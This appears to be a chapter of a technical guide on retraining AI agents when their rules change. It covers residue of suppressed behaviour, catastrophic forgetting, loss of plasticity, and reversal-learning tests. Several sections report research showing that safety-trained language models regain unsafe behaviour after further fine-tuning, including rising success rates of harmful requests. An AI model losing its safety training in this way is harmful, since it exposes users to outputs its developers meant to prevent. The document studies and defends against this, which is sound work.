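- After many revisions, the chatbot needs more and more examples to learn each new rule, because its network has lost plasticity.

People call all three forgetting, but a remedy for one can make another worse. Resetting a network's weights restores its plasticity but erases the norms it has learned. Protecting what it has learned also preserves the residue of the old rules.

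### Why suppressed behaviour can return

Retraining makes the new answer more likely than the old one without necessarily removing whatever in the weights produced the old one. Its effect also weakens as the model learns the new answer. When a model chooses between two answers, each training example pushes it toward the new one in proportion to the probability that it still gives the old one, so an example pushes only a fiftieth as hard at 99% compliance as at 50%. Later training on something else can then make the old answer the more likely one again.

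Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a model tends to keep the behaviour it learned in pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of general text. Rebound means that a model trained away from that behaviour returns to it quickly when trained back towards it.

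Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor. Common text can have short codes and rare text long ones, so a model that predicts text well can also store it in few bits. A word fragment that the model expects with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one that it expects with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. But a model has limited capacity. The paper represents the possible texts as a branching tree and assumes that the model can store only the top layers. If several datasets $D_i$ share one tree, the weight of each branch is an average in which larger datasets count for more:

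$$p = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the branch's weight in dataset $D_i$ alone, and $|D_i|$ is the size of that dataset. The largest dataset therefore determines most of the codes.

Now take a large dataset $D_1$, such as the pre-training text, and a small one $D_2$, such as the examples that teach a norm. Someone adds a third, even smaller dataset $D_3$. Ji and colleagues derive that the model then compresses both earlier datasets less well, but that $D_2$ suffers far more:

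$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The quantity $\gamma_i$ measures how badly the model compresses $D_i$, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If $D_1$ is 1,000 times as large as $D_2$, a disturbance that barely affects the model's fit to general text can undo much of what it learned from the small dataset. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

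The argument could also apply to a revision. If a developer taught the old norm with 100,000 examples and its replacement with 1,000, later training on unrelated data should damage the replacement first. But the derivation treats the model as if it compressed all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data tends to have the most influence. The derivation also assumes a particular statistical distribution of texts, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

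### Measuring resistance and rebound

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model and saved three snapshots during training. They collected each snapshot's answers to new prompts, then trained later snapshots on earlier answers (a step back) and earlier snapshots on later answers (a step forward). Across three models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots, the training loss was lower for the step back in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. For Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 from the second snapshot to the first and 0.202 in the other direction.

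The 27 out of 27 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two losses in each comparison come from different texts, and an early snapshot's answers may just be easier to predict.

The rebound experiment is closer to a revision. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models that had seen the most desired examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up the worst. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The drop was steeper in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

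The counting agent from the previous section does the opposite, since more lessons in a norm always make it slower to give the norm up. Part of the fast drop may occur because a model that strongly favours safe answers gives unsafe ones a very low probability, so each unsafe example changes its weights more. This wouldn't explain why the model ends up with a lower score than one that had less safety training.

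These models returned to the old behaviour because the researchers trained them on it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data can have a similar effect. They took models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen at random. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

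The effect depended on the size of each example's gradient, which determines how much the example changes the weights. Training Qwen on the fifth of the examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with medium gradients. The large-gradient examples also left Qwen's outputs closer to those of the pre-trained model (a KL divergence of 0.14 versus 0.18) and further from those of the safety-trained model (0.25 versus 0.17). LLaMA showed the same pattern.

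This gives the idea of rebound only modest support. Bach and colleagues found a weak tendency for the large gradients to point back towards the pre-trained weights in the final layers and none in the middle ones, and they call the evidence preliminary. They also found that the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which differ from a chatbot's wordy style. The drift may therefore begin with a change of format unrelated to safety.

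### Extinguished fear in rats

Animals also return to behaviour that training seemed to have removed. A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. But the freezing often returns after a long delay or a reminder shock. The usual explanation is that extinction teaches the rat something new and leaves the original association in place.

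*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of when this happens. In the model, the rat assumes that hidden causes produce what it observes and uses Bayes' rule on each trial to infer which cause is active.

The rat then updates its expectations only for the cause it considers active, moving them a fraction of the way towards what it has just observed. With the paper's parameters, three shocks raise the expected probability of a shock from 0.05 to about 0.79. A tone without a shock now has a probability of 0.21 under the dangerous cause and 0.95 under a new one, so it is 4.6 times as likely if the situation has changed. After enough such trials, the rat concludes that it is in a different, safe situation. From then on it updates only the safe cause, and the expected probability of a shock under the dangerous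 cause stays at about 0.79.

The model also gives more weight to causes that were active recently. A day after extinction, the safe cause is more recent, but a month later both are about equally old, so the rat again considers the dangerous cause plausible. This fits an earlier experiment by Gershman and colleagues, in which rats showed no significant return of fear after a day but froze significantly more after 30 days.

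If an abrupt change makes the rat treat extinction as a separate situation, a gradual one should make it revise the original association instead. Gershman and colleagues tested this by including five shocks among the 24 extinction trials. For one group, the shocks became rarer, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. For another, they became more frequent, on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. Only one shock differed between the schedules, coming on trial 3 in the first and trial 13 in the second, yet much less fear returned in the first group.

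Song and colleagues built their model to explain these results, so the results aren't an independent test of it. An earlier latent-cause model had failed to explain the difference between the two schedules, and the team had to add several assumptions, such as that rats settle on a single explanation between sessions. Their model reproduces the order of the groups but not the rates of freezing.

The parallel with neural networks is only suggestive. Training a model on a few examples of its old behaviour resembles giving a rat a reminder shock. But a network's weights don't change while nobody trains it, so nothing in it corresponds to fear that returns with time alone. The compression argument also explains rebound by the sizes of the datasets alone, without hidden causes.

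A network could still learn a revision as a separate situation if the new training examples shared something that the old ones lacked. If every example of the 14-day rule began with the same new greeting, the chatbot might learn to apply the rule only after that greeting and continue to accept late returns everywhere else. Ji and colleagues always switched abruptly to the opposite examples, so their experiments don't show whether gradual retraining would leave less residue. Gradual retraining would also mean rewarding the old behaviour for longer, which would be unacceptable for a serious prohibition.

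The mechanism suggests some precautions, although these experiments didn't test them. A developer can train the model on the changed cases in every context where the old norm applied. She can also include some of these examples in every later round of training and retest the changed cases after each one, even if the new data seems unrelated. Measuring how quickly the model relearns the old norm can reveal traces of it that don't appear in the model's ordinary answers.

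### How retraining erases norms that should have stayed

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many situations. Suppose the chatbot scores each return and accepts it if the score is positive. A late return adds a weight of 2 to the score, and a recalled product adds a weight of 1, so the chatbot accepts both ordinary late returns (score 2) and late returns of recalled products (score 3).

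The developer now trains the chatbot to refuse late returns, using only products that had not been recalled. The first weight falls to −2, while the weight for recalls stays at 1. The score for a recalled child seat on day 20 is now −2 + 1 = −1, so the chatbot refuses it. If the developer had included some recalled products, training would have raised the weight for recalls above 2 and kept the exception.

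This kind of forgetting appears as errors on unchanged cases immediately after retraining, whereas residue may appear only much later. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models learn from a succession of datasets, groups the remedies into three families. Rehearsal replays stored examples, regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before, and architecture-based methods give each task its own additional weights or parts of the network.

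The survey also compares seven methods on the same model and two collections of language tasks. With plain sequential training, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40.1 points from its peak. With elastic weight consolidation, a form of regularisation, it fell by 28.4 points. With O-LoRA, which confines each task's changes to directions that earlier tasks didn't use, it fell by 9.1.

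The correct answers to those tasks never changed, but after a revision some earlier behaviour should disappear. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models often confuse this with ordinary forgetting. They distinguish alignment forgetting, where a model stops following a norm that still holds, from alignment conflict, where two norms require incompatible behaviour. They conclude that most current methods address only alignment forgetting.

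According to the survey, the usual training objective adds a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy. Like the KL penalty in ordinary preference training, this penalty applies to both changed and unchanged cases, so it helps preserve the acceptance of ordinary returns on day 20 and of recalled child seats.

### LifeAlign protects every earlier preference

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for teaching a language model one set of preferences after another, using three kinds of protection against forgetting.

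The first is a buffer of old preference pairs. After each dataset, LifeAlign stores a random 20% of the pairs and mixes them into the next round of training.

It also changes the DPO loss so that training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong. Let $r$ be the margin by which the model in training favours the preferred answer, relative to the reference model and scaled by $\beta$. The loss for a pair is

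$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\sigma(r))^2 \log \sigma(r)$$

The squared factor is about 0.002 at $r = 3$, so a pair the model has already learned well has almost no effect. At $r = -3$ it is about 0.91, so a pair the model gets badly wrong has nearly its full effect.

Finally, LifeAlign edits the weight change from each round of training. It first removes small components as noise, then splits the remaining change into a part that overlaps with changes from earlier rounds and a part that doesn't. It multiplies the overlapping part by a constant (0.5 in the main experiments) and leaves the other part unchanged.

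Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn, covering instruction following, general questions, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Another language model scored the answers. The last column shows the average change in score on the first five datasets, from when the model had learned each one to the end of training.

| Method | Average score at the end | Change on earlier datasets |
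|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Replay of stored examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all six datasets together | 57.0 | – |
| A separate model for each dataset | 54.8 | – |

Editing the weight changes did the most to prevent forgetting. Without it, the model lost 4.5 points on earlier datasets, while without the modified loss it lost almost nothing. The results varied between models, with LLaMA-3.1-8B gaining 2.1 points on earlier datasets and Mistral-7B losing 1.7.

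None of the main experiments reversed an earlier preference, and each part of LifeAlign would interfere with a reversal. The buffer would still contain pairs with the old labels, and the modified loss would give these pairs more influence once the model began to favor the new answers. If the training data for a question contained five new pairs for every old pair with the opposite label, the model's implied preference for the new answer would settle at 83% under ordinary DPO, but at about 65% under LifeAlign's loss.

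A developer could fix this by deleting the outdated pairs from the buffer, but the editing step is harder to adapt. Suppose a model has two weights, and earlier training raised the first from 0 to 4. To retire the old norm and learn something else, new training would change the weights by (−4, 3). LifeAlign halves the overlapping part and applies (−2, 3), which leaves the first weight at 2, half of its earlier increase. The method stores one change per dataset, not one per norm, so a developer who removed a stored change to allow the reversal would also remove the protection for everything else the model learned from that dataset.

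### Leaving out the examples that cause drift

Bach and colleagues used their finding about large gradients to develop a method for selecting training data. From each batch, the method discards examples with unusually low or high loss, measures the gradients of the rest, and trains only on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. It doesn't require stored safety examples.

They trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

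| Model | All examples | O-LoRA | Medium gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

The success rates varied widely from stage to stage, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for LLaMA under the new method, so the method's small advantage over O-LoRA is uncertain. Its improvement over training on all examples is clearer. On a broader set of attacks, the new method cut the success rate against LLaMA from 27.8% to 5.0%, while elastic weight consolidation raised it slightly, to 31.0%.

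Selecting examples also protected ordinary skills. Qwen3's accuracy in mathematics was 61.8% at the end of training with selected examples. When it trained on all examples, its accuracy dropped to 44.1% after the medical questions. Limiting the size of every gradient helped much less, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. Selecting examples requires 51% more computation.

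Training only on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median would work badly as a way to teach a revision. A chatbot that accepts 99% of returns on day 20 gives a refusal a very low probability, so examples of the new rule have high losses and large gradients. If 10 examples in a batch of 100 teach the new rule and have the largest gradients, a method that keeps the 20 closest to the median will discard all 10. The chatbot would then keep the old rule because it never trained on the new one.

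A developer could instead apply the filter only to data unrelated to the revised rule. TRACE similarly penalises departures from the old model only on preference pairs that still comply with the new rules. Chen and colleagues suggest storing safety norms in frozen layers and other preferences in small additional modules that developers can replace. They call this promising, but it would help with a revision only if the norm that changes has its own module.

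### When a network can no longer learn

A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, even when it doesn't need to preserve its earlier behaviour. Researchers have identified several signs of this loss of plasticity.

Some units become inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and no error signal passes through it then. If its input becomes negative for every example, the unit stops learning. As more units become inactive, the network has fewer left for learning a new norm.

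Weights also tend to grow during training, which makes each update matter less. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this with the effective learning rate. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, so that multiplying all the weights by the same number barely changes the output. Only the weights' relative sizes then matter. If $\eta$ is the learning rate that the designer sets and $\|\theta\|$ is the overall size of the weights, the effective learning rate is

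$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2} \ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|} \ \text{ for Adam}$$

Adam is a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its own step size. If the weights triple, the effective learning rate falls to a ninth with gradient descent and to a third with Adam, even though the designer hasn't changed any setting.

One way to measure plasticity is to give the network a small, arbitrary task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to a network's current outputs and train it briefly to reproduce the altered values. If $L$ is the error before this training and $L'$ the error afterwards, plasticity is

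$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L - L'}{L}$$

A network that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. One that reduces it only to 0.45 has a plasticity of 0.1 and would probably be slow to learn a revised norm.

### From the simulated ant to the drone

*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (Karasahin, Wu and Kocer, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, was trained to walk while the friction of the ground kept changing. The ant was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It at first learned to adjust its gait after each change, but gradually lost this ability. Two additions reduced the problem: a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) and a procedure that keeps reinitialising a few little-used units.

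Karasahin and colleagues found a similar collapse in a simulated drone that had to hover in one place while the wind changed every 2 million steps over 20 million steps of training. With ordinary PPO, the drone's performance collapsed after about 10 million steps, and it succeeded in only 30% of attempts in the final test. With L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, it succeeded in 88%. The researchers' own method, which also adjusts the learning rate according to recent rewards and losses, reached 90%, so almost all of the improvement came from the penalty on large weights.

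### Resets, normalisation and a warmer learning rate

Bordne and Biedenkapp compared two other remedies on three simulated bodies that had to walk or run. One reinitialised the whole network every 200,000 steps and let it relearn from stored experience, and the other added normalisation layers. The researchers also added random noise to what the agents observed or did, because real sensors and motors are imprecise.

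Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and across all three tasks their relative advantage grew as observations became noisier. Adding normalisation to resets made the results worse at every level of observation noise but improved them when actions were noisy. On the easiest task, observation noise helped preserve plasticity, perhaps because it stopped the agent from settling too early on a simple way of running.

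Overestimated rewards were sometimes a bigger problem than low plasticity. In the hardest running task with noisy observations, agents without either remedy began to expect absurdly high rewards, and training never recovered. Agents lost the most plasticity early in training, so Bordne and Biedenkapp consider resetting often at the start and less often later. They ran each setting only five times, and the task stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't show how well resets prepare an agent for a changed norm.

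After a revision, the developer would have to relabel or remove the changed cases in the stored experience before resetting the agent, or the agent would relearn the old norm. The stored experience must also cover the unchanged norms well, because the reset erases those too.

Lyle and colleagues propose a milder remedy, which they call re-warming. After each update, their method scales the weights back to their original size so that their growth can't reduce the effective learning rate. It then temporarily raises the learning rate, either on a schedule or when a detector flags an unusual change in the training error.

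Lyle and colleagues based the idea on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. In one experiment, a small network learned addition with numbers that wrap around at 117, like hours on a clock. It trained on a fifth of the 13,689 possible sums and usually memorised them within about 1,000 steps, long before it could answer the others. Lyle and colleagues suggest that the network must then replace its early features with better ones, and that a network facing new data must do the same with features it learned from old data. They report that re-warming helped networks generalise in this task, in image classification with a growing dataset, and in reinforcement learning.

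The higher learning rate has to be temporary, because a network also needs small steps to refine its answers. Re-warming doesn't select which features to overwrite, so a developer who uses it after a revision should train on unchanged cases at the same time.

### What this implies for large language models

These results come from networks much smaller than commercial language models. The drone's policy network had two layers of 64 units, and the network that learned addition had a single attention block, whereas large language models have dozens.

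Experiments on language models provide some indirect evidence that long training doesn't always reduce plasticity. A model trained with LifeAlign on six datasets in a row scored slightly higher on average than separate models trained on one dataset each. If learning the first five datasets had seriously damaged its plasticity, its average would probably have been lower. In Schulz's button-pressing experiments, earlier training even made small language models learn faster.

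But six datasets are few compared with the revisions a company might make over several years. LifeAlign also trains small additional sets of weights on top of a pre-trained model, so its results may not apply to methods that update the whole network each time. A developer who worries about a long chain of retraining can occasionally return to the original pre-trained model and teach it all the current norms at once. This takes more computation than another update, but it removes the leftover effects of earlier revisions and any accumulated loss of plasticity.

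| Problem | Mechanism | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | Retraining suppresses the old norm without removing it | Old answers return in changed cases after further training or in new contexts | Train on changed cases in varied contexts, and keep some of them in later training |
| Catastrophic forgetting | New training alters weights that unchanged cases also use | Errors in unchanged cases right after retraining | Mix in unchanged cases, and remove outdated examples from anything that protects old behaviour |
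| Loss of plasticity | Units become inactive, and growing weights make each update smaller | The network learns new data more slowly than a fresh one | Penalise large weights, reset the network, or raise the learning rate temporarily |

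## Testing whether an agent has adapted

If the shop's retrained chatbot refuses an ordinary return on day 20, the owner knows it has learned something. She doesn't know whether it now also refuses returns of recalled products, how many wrong answers it gave while learning, or how easily it would revert to the 30-day rule. To find out, she has to test several kinds of cases, measure more than once, and compare the chatbot with models with different training histories.

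### A procedure for one revision

1. Write the test cases before any training on the new rules. They should include changed cases (an ordinary return on day 20), unchanged cases (day 5, day 40, a recalled child seat on day 20) and borderline cases (day 14 exactly, or a parcel that took a week to arrive). Two people label each case independently under both sets of rules. Writing the cases first keeps the developer from favouring ones that the retrained model happens to get right. If the two people disagree about a borderline case, the rule itself is unclear, and the model's answer shouldn't count as an error.
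2. Measure the agent under the old rules. A chatbot that already refused 60% of returns on day 20 never fully learned the old norm, so a high score after the revision would say little about its ability to adapt.
3. Apply the revision to one copy of the agent, and train a second copy for equally long without it. If both copies get worse on unchanged cases, the extra training caused the damage and the new rule did not.
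4. Measure repeatedly while the agent adapts, using frozen copies so that the test doesn't train it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that performance on earlier tasks can drop sharply when new training begins and then partly recover. A single measurement at the end would miss the drop.
5. Train another agent only on the new rules, starting from the same pre-trained model. If this agent reaches just 70% on the changed cases, the new rule is hard to learn or badly worded, and a retrained agent that also reaches 70% has no special difficulty in adapting.
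6. Restore the old rules on a copy and measure again. If the old behaviour returns unusually fast, retraining had suppressed it without removing it. This step also shows whether the developer could undo a mistaken revision.

If the agent does worse on unchanged cases in step 4, it may have lost the behaviour, or it may still be capable of it but fail to recognise which rule applies. Meinert and colleagues describe a study by Kessler and others that separated these causes by storing a policy for each objective and using rewards to choose among them. A developer testing a chatbot can more simply state the relevant rule in the prompt. If the chatbot then accepts the recalled child seat, it hasn't lost the ability to apply the exception.

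### Five measures

The adaptation lag is the number of training examples the agent needs before it gets more than half of the changed cases right and stays above half in later measurements. Requiring it to stay above half prevents one lucky measurement from ending the count.

The reward lost on the way depends on the whole path. If $r(n)$ is the agent's average reward after $n$ examples and $r^*$ is the final average reward of the agent trained only on the new rules, the loss over $N$ examples is

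$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ r^* - r(n) \right]$$

This estimates the dynamic regret after the revision, using the newly trained agent in place of the best policy. Suppose two agents both start at 4% compliance and reach 50% after 500 examples, where $r^*$ is 0.95 and each correct answer earns 1. An agent that stays at 4% until it jumps to 50% at the end loses about 455 in reward. One that improves steadily loses about 340, although its lag is the same. The loss matters most for agents that learn while they serve customers. If the shop retrains its chatbot offline, no customer sees the intermediate versions.

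Remaining old-norm behaviour is the share of changed cases in which the agent gives the answer that the old rules required. A chatbot that offers store credit on day 20 is wrong under both the old and new rules, so this error does not count. The newly trained agent may also give some old answers, perhaps because 30-day returns are common in its pre-training text, so the developer should subtract its rate of old answers from that of the agent being tested.

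The developer measures damage to unchanged cases as the drop in the agent's accuracy on them after the revision, minus any drop in the copy trained without the revision.

The last measure compares relearning the old norm with learning a new one of equal difficulty. If the agent needs $n_{\text{old}}$ examples to relearn the old norm and $n_{\text{new}}$ to learn the new one, its relearning advantage is

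$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

An agent that needs 40 examples for the old norm and 200 for the new one has an advantage of 80%.

To balance the difficulty, the developer can swap the roles of two norms. Half of her chatbots first learn to accept late returns but not to match competitors' prices, and the other half learn the opposite. All of them then learn to refuse both requests. Finally, she teaches one copy of each chatbot to accept late returns and another copy to match prices. Each norm is the old one for half the chatbots, so averaging the results largely cancels out any difference in difficulty.

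A chatbot may also relearn quickly because it learns everything quickly. Schulz designed his button-pressing test to separate these explanations. He trained each copy towards the sequence it had practised, its reversal, and two sequences that had never been rewarded. Faster learning on all four suggests greater plasticity, while faster learning on only the practised sequence suggests a residue. He measured after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, which captures rapid early changes with few measurements. Before the test, he cleared the prompt, reset the training algorithm's memory of past updates and standardised the scale of the weights, so that these couldn't explain a difference in speed.

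### Conditions to vary

An agent can adapt well in one situation and badly in another, so the developer should repeat the test under different conditions. For example, in one test she can announce the rule change in the prompt, and in another she can leave the agent to infer it from the evaluator's verdicts. An agent that adapts only after an announcement can follow written rules but may miss a change that isn't written down.

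She can also make the change suddenly or gradually. Going from 30 days to 14 all at once is the same total change as going down in eight steps of two days, so a difference in the results comes from the pace.

Finally, she can vary how closely the test resembles the old training. If the chatbot learned the 30-day rule from short chat messages, she can present the same cases as chat messages and as long emails. A chatbot that accepts late returns only in chat messages has learned the revision as a special case.

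Combining these choices gives eight conditions. A developer who can't run them all can start with the one closest to how customers will use the agent and then change one feature at a time, for a total of four conditions.

### An example with invented figures

In this invented example, the shop's chatbot gives the new correct answer in 4% of the cases where the rule change altered the answer. After retraining, it gives the new answer in 91% of them, while a chatbot trained only on the new rules reaches 95%. The possible improvement is therefore 95 − 4 = 91 points. The retrained chatbot gains 91 − 4 = 87 points, or 96% of the possible improvement.

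On unchanged cases, its accuracy falls from 97% to 93%. This looks small, but the error rate has more than doubled, from 3% to 7%. Whether a single average would reveal the damage depends on how many changed cases the test contains:

| Share of changed cases in the test | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 93.0% |

When half or a tenth of the cases are changed, the average rises and hides the damage. If only 1% of real requests are changed cases, the chatbot makes more mistakes overall than before retraining. The two effects balance when about 4.4% of requests are changed cases, assuming all mistakes are equally bad. The developer should therefore report the two results separately and use the shop's actual mix of requests to decide whether to release the model.

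The number of cases also limits what she can conclude. Suppose she tested 200 changed and 1,000 unchanged cases. The 4-point difference between the retrained and the newly trained chatbot would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 4-point drop on unchanged cases would have a standard error of about 1 point, so it is almost certainly real.

An agent that passes every test may still violate the norm occasionally. If it does so with probability $p$ in each of 300 independent trials, the chance of seeing no violation is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 5% when $p = 0.01$, so 300 trials without a violation show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 such requests a day could commit 100 violations daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. The trials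 must be independent, so 300 rewordings of one request don't count as 300 trials.

The developer should also repeat the training itself. In the puzzle world, most runs learned to switch tools for every rule or for none, so an average switch rate of 50% could mean that about half the runs failed completely.

### Reversal learning and card sorting

Psychologists developed the basic form of such tests for people and animals. In reversal learning, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which usually earns a reward. The experimenter then swaps the reward probabilities without saying so and counts how many trials the participant takes to switch.

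The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, uses three rules. The participant matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The experimenter tells her whether each match was right, but not which feature counts. After a run of correct matches, the experimenter changes the rule without warning.

The person sorting can't avoid the first mistake after the rule changes, because she doesn't yet know about the change. If she keeps sorting by the old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong, she makes a perseverative error. If she abandons the right rule just after feedback has confirmed it, she makes a set-loss error. When an agent's norms are revised, perseverative errors suggest that the old norm persists, while set-loss errors suggest that the agent holds the new norm only weakly.

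Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, use a broader measure, which counts a return to any rule that feedback has excluded since the last change:

$$\text{perseverative rate} = \frac{\text{turns on which the agent follows an excluded rule}}{\text{turns on which at least one rule is excluded}}$$

Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape, and the agent then sorts by colour, colour, number, colour, shape and shape. Colour is excluded from the second turn onwards. The agent still sorts by colour on two of those five turns, a rate of 40%. Sorting by number is also a mistake, but it doesn't count because it is a sensible guess.

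Repeating an old choice can come from slow learning or from a tendency to repeat choices whatever their outcome. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, model both:

$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(Q_A - Q_B) - \phi(C_A - C_B)}}$$

$Q$ is the learned value of an option, $C$ records how often the agent has recently chosen it, and $\beta$ and $\phi$ are the respective weights on $Q$ and $C$. If an agent has chosen A for a long time, $C_A - C_B$ is close to 1. With $\phi = 2$, it still chooses A 88% of the time when feedback has made the two learned values equal. Earlier answers in a conversation might have a similar effect on a language model. A developer can check this by asking the same question in a new conversation.

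Hoxha and colleagues also simulated which tendencies would evolve. Populations of 1,000 agents played games of 160 trials over 200 generations. In each generation, the worst 5% of agents dropped out and the best 5% left two descendants. A tendency to repeat choices did not survive in any of the nine settings with reversals. The agents evolved a tendency to alternate, which helped them anticipate the next reversal. In games with seven reversals, this tendency was about four times as strong when the reversals came at fixed intervals as when they came at random.

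Frequent, regular reversals can reward an agent that switches out of habit. A test of adaptation should therefore also contain long periods in which nothing changes, and the agent should lose points for switching during them.

### Early results with language models

Early language models did poorly at card sorting. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kennedy and Nowak in which GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 25.1% accuracy after the rule switched from colour to shape. Choosing at random among four cards would score about 25%, so the accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model was still sorting by colour or guessing.

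*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, on seven psychological tasks. In the card-sorting task, the rule changed every 12 trials. The models' average accuracy was 80% when the rule was shape, 44% when it was colour and 26% when it was number. When the same rules were repeated, accuracy was 76%, 47% and 45%. Many models, including strong ones such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell back on sorting by shape whatever the current rule was. The high score when shape returned may therefore reflect this habit more than successful adaptation.

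Another task swapped two reward probabilities, 80% and 20%, halfway through. The weakest models stayed with their old choice. Most of the others used the simple strategy of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss.

Switching after each loss failed in a third task, where the winning option changed every two trials. An agent that had noticed this pattern would get every trial right, but none of the models did. An agent that switches after each loss gets the first trial after every change wrong and the second right, so it scores 50%. An agent that always chose the same option would also score 50%, so the average reward can't distinguish a responsive agent from one that never adapts.

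### Predicting an adaptation and making one

A model may predict how others adapt to a change and still fail to adapt itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found this with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments.

The reversal task had two options. For the first 50 trials, option 1 gave a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gave one 20% of the time, and then the probabilities swapped. In one test, Centaur predicted the next choice in a record produced by a simulated learner. In another, Centaur made its own choices and received rewards for them, in 32 runs with different random seeds.

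Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than the larger version of the original Llama, but it adapted less well when it made its own choices. In some runs it chose option 1 throughout, even after the swap. In others it switched between the two options as if choosing at random. In a card-sorting task that wasn't part of its training, it also made substantially more perseverative and set-loss errors than people did.

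Namazova and colleagues explain how accurate predictions can hide such a failure. If a participant switches once in 100 trials, a program that always predicts a repetition is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it would never switch if it made the choices itself. Similarly, if a developer tests revised norms by showing the chatbot a transcript in which somebody has already refused several late returns, the chatbot may just continue the pattern. She should also test it on a whole conversation in which all the earlier answers are its own.

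### Newer models and broader changes

By 2026, card sorting in text had become easy for the strongest models. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. A model had to make five correct matches in a row before the rule changed, and its score for each rule was five divided by the number of attempts it needed. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The top models matched or exceeded the human range on text but did worse when the cards were images. With image cards, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule.

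A harder test is whether an agent can apply feedback on one case to cases it hasn't yet seen under the new rule. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and models four nonsense words, each with a correct response of "left" or "right". From time to time, all four correct responses reversed. An agent that understands the change can reverse all four of its responses after a single mistake, while one that learns each word separately makes a new mistake on each.

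Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing this kind of inference if accuracy on the trial after the first mistake was reliably above chance. Models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, met this standard less often than people did. Among open-weight models, larger ones met it more often. In qualifying sessions, accuracy on that trial was over 90% for people and about 80% for models. These figures are partly circular, because the researchers used the same trial to select the sessions.

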